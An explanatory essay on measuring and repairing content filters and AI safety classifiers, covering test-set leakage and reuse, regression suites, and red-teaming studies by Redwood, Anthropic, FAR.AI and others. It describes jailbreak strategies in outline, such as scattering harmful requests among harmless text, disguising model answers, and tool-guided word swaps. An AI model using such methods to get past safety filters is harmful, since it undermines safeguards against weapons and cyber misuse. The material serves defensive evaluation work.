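Sometimes performance falls even when nobody has changed the policy. Pinterest watches for this in the language model that labels items for its prevalence estimates, because an unnoticed drop in the model's quality would bias those estimates. The model replaced a majority vote of three people, cutting costs more than thirtyfold and returning labels ten times faster.

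The fixed versions of the golden set help Pinterest find out why results got worse. A worse result on an old version suggests that the system changed, while a worse result only on new items suggests that the content changed.

A change in the system might be a software bug, an update to another program it depends on, or random variation in the model's output. Pinterest deliberately chooses new items unlike those already in the golden set, so they may be harder than the old ones even if ordinary traffic hasn't changed. A poor result on them therefore needs some caution, and a random sample of recent content is a useful comparison.

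### Dividing the cases

After the team has settled the label and the policy, it can decide how to use the failure and its variants. If it has 100 variants of the split phone number, it could train the filter on 90 and put the other ten, with the original case, in the regression suite. The suite only has to show whether this fault has returned, so it doesn't matter that the filter has trained on similar cases.

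The held-out set is for testing how the filter handles cases it hasn't learned from, so it needs seeds with no variants in the training data.

A classifier can score much higher on a test if it was trained on variants of the test cases, as an experiment with software bugs shows. In *RXSynth*, Eslamloo and Roy (2026) generated 4,275 synthetic pairs of faulty and repaired Java code from 170 real pairs. They trained a classifier on the synthetic code and tested whether it could tell faulty from repaired code in the real pairs. They measured its performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The AUC was 0.83 when the training data included variants of the test cases, but only 0.57 when it didn't.

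The team recorded every real bug that seeded each synthetic pair, and dropped a pair from training if any of those bugs was in the test set. If the program couldn't identify a source, it stopped with an error. Removing duplicates would not have caught those pairs, because none of the synthetic code exactly reproduced a seed, and even the closest match shared fewer than half of its five-token sequences.

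Other kinds of leak may be harmless. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a comparison across 2,047 datasets, found almost no effect from using the test data to decide how to scale the inputs. The effect of leaks that let a model memorise cases varied with the model's capacity and the number of duplicates. A large filter trained on many variants per seed is therefore at particular risk.

Splitting by seed may not be enough if the seeds come from the same source. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts using 18 public datasets. One classifier had an AUC of 0.997 on unseen prompts from familiar datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. Many datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could do well by recognising each dataset's format. The gap also appeared in datasets with both kinds of prompt.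 A filter team can run the same check by holding out all cases from one red-teamer or one generator.

### Why a reused test set becomes too flattering

Even with a clean split, test scores become too optimistic if the team keeps using them to choose between versions. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a filter, each with a true miss rate of 10%, and tests them all on the same 500 violations. Each version should miss about 50, but some will miss fewer by chance. If their errors are independent, the best version will miss only 37 or 38 on average, so the team will report a miss rate of about 7.5% for a filter that really misses 10%.

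The distortion is proportionally larger for rarer failures. If all 20 versions have a true miss rate of 1%, there is a 56% chance that the best one will miss at most one of the 500 violations, for an apparent miss rate of 0.2% or less.

The worst-case error in test scores is larger when developers use each result to design the next version. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), if a team fixes *k* versions in advance and tests them on *n* cases, the error grows only with √(log *k*/*n*). If each version depends on earlier scores, the error can grow exponentially faster in *k*, and the guaranteed limit on it becomes useless once there are as many versions as test cases.

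Ordinary tuning seems to do much less damage. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) compares choosing settings on the test set with choosing them on separate data, using 36,000 trained models. Tuning on the test set inflated the scores, but usually by less than the normal variation between training runs, and it hardly changed the ranking of the models. On one set of images, the two methods gave the same test score in 48% of runs, nearly always because both led to the same settings.

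That result is only partly reassuring for a filter team. The experiment measured ordinary accuracy and chose among 30 combinations of learning rate and other settings at a time. A team that reads the held-out failures and writes training examples to fix them gives the filter far more information about the test than choosing settings does.

Detailed scores also reveal more about a held-out test set than a single overall score does. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of systems that chose at random between two models, then using the feedback to combine them into a final system. On average, the final system falsely came first in 49% of trials when the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, and in 95% when the attacker saw scores for separate tasks. Nobody knows how often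 normal development has a similar effect, but a team that publishes held-out results for every policy category takes a greater risk than one that publishes only an overall score.

### Keeping the held-out score honest

A team can limit the damage by controlling who sees the results. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which one group owns the test set and developers learn only whether each version passed. The owners decide in advance how many versions they will test. When they reach that number, an alarm goes off and they supply a new test set. The developers can then use the old one for development.

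Even a pass or fail reveals something. After 32 tests there are 2³² possible sequences of passes and failures, each of which could lead the developers to a different version. The test has to be large enough to protect against all of them. For a claim at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.01%, based on a test with no failures, the number of independent cases is about

*n* = ln(number of possible versions / 0.05) / 0.0001.

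| Use of the test set | Possible versions | Cases needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| One version | 1 | 30,000 |
| 32 versions, with results hidden from developers | 32 | 65,000 |
| 32 versions, stopping at the first pass | 32 | 65,000 |
| 32 versions, with every result revealed | 2³² | 252,000 |

If the team stops using a test set at the first pass, the developers learn little about it, because they have seen only failures until then. Renggli and colleagues include a similar option, in which the team replaces the test set as soon as the result changes.

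Other methods release the score itself but make it less precise. The "reusable holdout" in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) adds random noise and reveals information from the test set only when the test result clearly differs from the training result. Cross-validation, which repeatedly divides the same data into training and test portions, does not solve the problem. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) builds on methods that round results to a coarse grid and correct for the number of attempts. Its procedures also account for the similarity between successive versions, so they approved substantially more good updates while still controlling the rate of bad ones.

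Developers still need to learn from the details of failures. They can study every case in a separate development set and keep the held-out set for the final decision.

### Checks before release

Unlike the held-out set, the regression suite tests only whether old faults have returned. Even if the filter handles all 2,000 past failures in the suite correctly, the result doesn't estimate the current failure rate, because users may have moved on to tricks that aren't in the suite. If one case fails, the resulting 0.05% isn't an estimate of that rate either, and the useful response is to find out why that fault came back.

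The test suite should include past false alarms as well as misses. The team needs to relabel it whenever the policy changes, or new versions of the filter will have to follow outdated rules to pass.

Every repair also needs a check on permitted messages, because a filter can pass the whole test suite by blocking too much. The team can run the old and new versions on a million recent messages and have people review only those where the decisions differ. Suppose the new version blocks 200 messages that the old one passed, and reviewers find that 195 of them are permitted. At 100 million messages a day, the repair would stop 500 more violations daily but wrongly block 19,500 more messages. Reviewers should also read any messages that only the old version blocked, since these may be violations that the new version lets through.

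### What to repair first

Frequency alone is a poor way to rank repairs. A rare failure may do more harm if many people see it or if its consequences are severe. A simple score multiplies the three:

priority = misses per day × people exposed per miss × severity.

| Weakness | Misses per day | People exposed per miss | Severity | Priority |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Misspelt insults in group chat | 60 | 8 | 1 | 480 |
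| Phone numbers split between players | 10 | 2 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Hateful announcements to a whole game | 1 | 500 | 10 | 5,000 |

The most common failure ranks last. The severity weights are value judgements, so the policy's owners should set them before anyone knows which repair would be easiest. The owners should also consider what a message may lead to. Roblox, for example, treats requests for personal information strictly because they can be a first step towards more serious harm. For the gravest failures, one confirmed case should be enough to start a repair, whatever its score, because multiplying severity by a tiny estimated frequency could put a threat to a child's life at the bottom of the list.

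Retraining can be too slow for such a case. Roblox is exploring rules that an AI system would create from user reports, so that the company can respond before a new model is ready. A temporary rule needs the same check on permitted traffic as a retrained filter, and an expiry date so that someone has to decide whether to keep it.

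## Whether repeated rounds of attack and repair make filters more reliable

Repeatedly finding and repairing failures could make a filter more reliable in two ways. The filter may fail less often on ordinary traffic, or its failures may become harder to find on purpose. A repair can achieve either one without the other.

Suppose users send 10,000 violating messages a day and a filter misses 100 of them. In 99 cases the user happened to phrase the message unusually, and in one case the user knew a disguise that always works.

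| | Misses per day | Miss rate | Chance that the disguise works |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before any repair | 100 | 1% | 100% |
| After repairing 90 of the unusual phrasings | 10 | 0.1% | 100% |
| After repairing only the disguise | 99 | 0.99% | 0% |

Repairing the filter to catch the phrasings makes it ten times better on ordinary traffic but no better against anyone who knows the disguise. The miss rate barely changes when the filter is repaired to catch the disguise, so a random sample of traffic would probably not show any improvement.

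Over time, though, poor resistance to attack can also raise the ordinary miss rate. If the team repairs only the phrasings, and the disguise then spreads until 500 people a day use it, the miss rate will rise from 0.1% to almost 5%.

### Redwood's injury classifier

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), measured both kinds of reliability at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A classifier had to block any new sentence that described an injury to a character. The team chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them.

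After training a first version on ordinary story extracts, the team attacked and retrained it in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote injuries by hand and submitted those that the classifier scored below 0.05.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' examples, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier passed.
3. Contractors rewrote extracts with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

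People labelled all the results and found an injury in only 21% of the paraphrases used for training. Each version of the classifier trained on 166,210 examples, with the new examples replacing ordinary ones, so a later version could not do better merely by having more data.

For the final tests, the team set the blocking threshold at about 0.002, low enough to block roughly a quarter of harmless sentences. This did little damage because the language model could write another sentence, but a chat service can't expect its users to rewrite harmless messages that its filter blocks.

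| | Before the three rounds | After the three rounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Injuries missed among 2,447 in ordinary extracts | 2 | 2 |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The retraining doubled the time needed to find a failure but made no visible difference on ordinary extracts. The ordinary miss rate may still have changed substantially, because two misses in 2,447 give an exact 95% interval of 0.01% to 0.30%. To detect a halving of the miss rate with 80% power, the team would have needed about 59,000 injuries for each version, if it tested each on a separate sample.

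The experiment also shows that a classifier's failure rate on ordinary text is a poor measure of how well it withstands attacks. The original classifier passed about 73,000 of the ordinary extracts, including the two misses. Someone reading passed extracts at random would have to read about 36,000 to find one miss. At ten seconds each, that would take 100 hours, whereas a contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes.

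Giving the attackers a tool cancelled much of the gain from retraining. Contractors took 26 minutes to beat the retrained classifier with the tool, compared with 20 minutes to beat the original without it.

The failures that contractors found in the final version were milder and often only implied an injury, but Ziegler and colleagues could still produce more blatant ones by searching in different ways. The team later acknowledged that it had fallen well short of its aim of building a classifier that, as far as anyone could tell, would never let an injury through. One researcher got an explicit description of a violent death past the final version in about 40 minutes.

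The team also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' examples. Many contractors had found a simple trick and used it repeatedly. The team had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, so those tricks kept working for too long. More frequent retraining might have forced the contractors to find new ones.

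### Repairing a filter from one example

Redwood's contractors wrote thousands of examples, but a team responding to a new attack may have only one. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether one is enough if a language model writes variants of it. For each of six known jailbreak strategies, they took one successful attack and asked a model to imitate it up to 1,000 times with other harmful requests. They then trained a filter on these imitations and harmless prompts.

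The filter screened prompts for three language models. On average across the three, the retraining cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%, or a factor of more than 240. The team also tried unfamiliar variants of each strategy, such as ones that used a different code or added another instruction. The success rate of these variants fell by 93.6%, or a factor of more than 15.

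To see how much the synthetic variants contributed, the team trained another filter on only the original examples, repeated until the dataset was the same size. Attacks on that filter succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar attacks. With 1,000 attempted variants per strategy, the average success rate fell to about 1.3%. The quality of the model generating the variants mattered less, although attacks succeeded about 40% less often with the strongest generator tested than with the weakest.

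One alternative to retraining the filter was to have a language model write text-matching rules from the same examples. These rules also cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they did much worse than the retrained filter on unfamiliar ones.

The number of harmless prompts the filter refused rose only slightly after retraining. That result may be too favourable, because the harmless prompts used in training and testing came from the same public collection, WildChat.

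The experiment is good evidence for generating variants of human findings, but it has two important limits. The filter had seen an example of every strategy in the test, so the "unfamiliar" attacks closely resembled known ones. The test also used only 100 harmful requests per strategy, so even if a strategy never succeeded against one of the models, its true success rate could be as high as 3% by the rule of three.

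Peng and colleagues add that attackers who know how the repairs work might design attacks to evade them. Rapid repair is also of little use if a single successful attack can do serious harm, because the team has to see an attack before it can respond.

### Anthropic's red-team campaigns

Anthropic has published results from several campaigns to attack successive filters for its Claude models. It trains these filters largely on synthetic data to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main aim was to find universal jailbreaks, which are single methods of attack that work on nearly all harmful questions in a subject.

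In the campaign that Sharma and colleagues reported in January 2025, about 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer ten test questions. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One had seemed to, but only because a software fault, which retraining the filter would not have fixed, let some text through after the filter had flagged it.

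The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version raised false alarms on only about 1.74% of traffic, but the participants never attacked it. The paper's best-known refusal figure, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, comes from another filter, which covered only chemical weapons and faced automated attacks. That figure is a rough estimate because it represents just 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

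Further attacks exposed two weaknesses in this design, which used separate filters for the user's prompt and the model's answer. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless material, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a replacement that checks the answer together with the prompt. Two later systems reduced the computation needed by using a lightweight filter to decide which exchanges needed closer checking.

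A "high-risk vulnerability" in these campaigns was an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The intervals below use the exact method and assume independent queries.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval | Production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 | 0.073% |
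| Prompt and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 | 0.050% |

The discovery rate fell by about half when Anthropic began to check prompts and answers together, but the interval for the new design contains the whole interval for the old one. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so a direct comparison is more informative. If both systems had the same true rate, the new one would do at least this well by chance about 25% of the time. The results fit anything from a 95% fall in the rate to a doubling. Anthropic would have needed about 2.2 million queries for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of the observed size.

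The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. A count that low would occur about 4% of the time if their true rate were the same as the old system's. This makes some improvement likely, but it doesn't show which change caused it.

False alarms fell too. In the 2026 comparison, refusals fell from 0.073% with separate filters to 0.050% with the final system, though the two systems in between refused even less. The often-quoted fall from 0.38% to 0.05% is larger, but it compares filters with different rules and different models. The clearest gain was in efficiency, since the final system needed about one-fortieth as much computing power as the first design that read prompts and answers together.

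### What a discovery rate measures

A discovery rate is the number of vulnerabilities found divided by the effort spent looking for them. It corrects for the size of a testing campaign but still depends on who is looking and what they have to gain.

One person may send thousands of queries while developing a single attack, so the queries in these campaigns are not independent and the intervals in the table are probably too narrow. Anthropic counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who weren't really red-teaming. A weaker filter refuses fewer queries, so this rule could exclude some of its attackers' queries and make its discovery rate look higher.

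Conditions also changed between campaigns. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking criteria and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. It also stopped charging queries against participants' credits. Better information and larger rewards should make discoveries more likely, but free queries may lead people to send more per idea, which would lower the rate. The filters guarded different Claude models, too, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt this had much effect on the first comparison.

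The two-stage system had the same discovery rate per query as the design before it, but attackers found its high-risk vulnerabilities in fewer hours, 33 on average. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. One discovery in 1,736 hours is compatible with a true average of one every 310 hours.

More skilled attackers can change the result. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system in 569,000 queries, but experts outside the programme found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

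The effect of expertise also appears in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), an announcement from the AI security nonprofit FAR.AI. The nonprofit combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, then ran them all on four AI models. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one subject.

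| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

For each attack tried, expert guidance produced about 12 times as many universal jailbreaks on Grok and 26 times as many on Gemini. The cost of finding a failure is easier to interpret than a failure rate per query, because we can compare it with what an attacker might be willing to spend. But a search that finds no failures sets only a loose lower limit on that cost. If the whole search cost $14,200, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the average cost of a discovery is above about $4,700. That limit applies only to attacks built in the same way from published techniques.

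Redwood's comparison was fairer in one respect, because every version of the classifier faced similar attackers, with the same tools and incentives, for about the same time. Each day, the team randomly assigned each contractor to one version without saying which. A filter team can do the same by testing the old version alongside the new one during a new campaign, instead of relying on its earlier results.

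### A failure found after release

The case of Claude Fable 5 also shows how repair works once a model is in public use. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 with filters against dangerous cybersecurity requests. Within days, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past them. The researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for all users.

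Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocked this technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also caused more false alarms on routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure is similar to the reduction that Peng and colleagues found for familiar attacks. Anthropic gave no figure for variants of the technique, which would better show whether the underlying weakness remained.

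It is also debatable whether the bypass was a serious failure. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. It had set the filter to block many requests that were probably harmless, and considered this one of them. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes another dispute soon after the launch, in which a hacker claimed to have broken the safeguards and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. A count of discovered failures is of little use unless everyone agrees in advance on what qualifies as a failure.

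Anthropic has proposed judging jailbreaks by four criteria: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks they work for, how much effort they take to use and how easily others could learn them. A team that scored jailbreaks this way could tell whether repairs had eliminated the worst failures or only the mild ones. Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

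### Whether repairs work against new attacks

Repairs clearly help against attacks similar to known ones. In Redwood's experiment, retraining the classifier on the handwritten examples and paraphrases made failures harder to find even with the rewriting tool, although the classifier had not yet trained on any examples made with that tool. In Peng and colleagues' tests, unfamiliar variants of known attacks also succeeded far less often after retraining. Anthropic's automated tests of its chemical-weapons filter included attack methods absent from the training data. The model blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts with the filter, compared with 14% without it.

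There is much less evidence that repairs work against an attacker who can study the new filter and respond. Fixed sets of attacks can't test this, because most were written to beat other systems. When Redwood's contractors could respond, they kept finding failures. The examples that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so most of these weaknesses had been there from the start and three rounds of retraining had not removed them.

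If each set of three rounds doubled the time needed to find a failure, as Redwood's did, raising that time from 26 minutes to 100 hours would take about eight more sets. Nobody knows whether the gains would continue at that pace. They could shrink as attackers turn to less familiar tricks, or grow if the remaining failures have only a few causes.

A repair that removes a shared cause of many failures may improve a filter more than one that adds training examples. Anthropic's switch to checking prompts and answers together is a plausible case, because it made a class of disguises detectable. The new design used the existing prompt filter without training it specifically for the new task.

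A filter team can test how well its repairs carry over to other attacks by leaving each known family of attacks out of training in turn and measuring that family's success rate before and after the filter trains on the others. It should then give new red-teamers a fixed amount of time with the old and new versions, without telling them which is which. If the left-out attacks succeed less often but the red-teamers beat both versions equally quickly, the repairs have generalised to other known attacks but not to the ones people invent in response to the filter.
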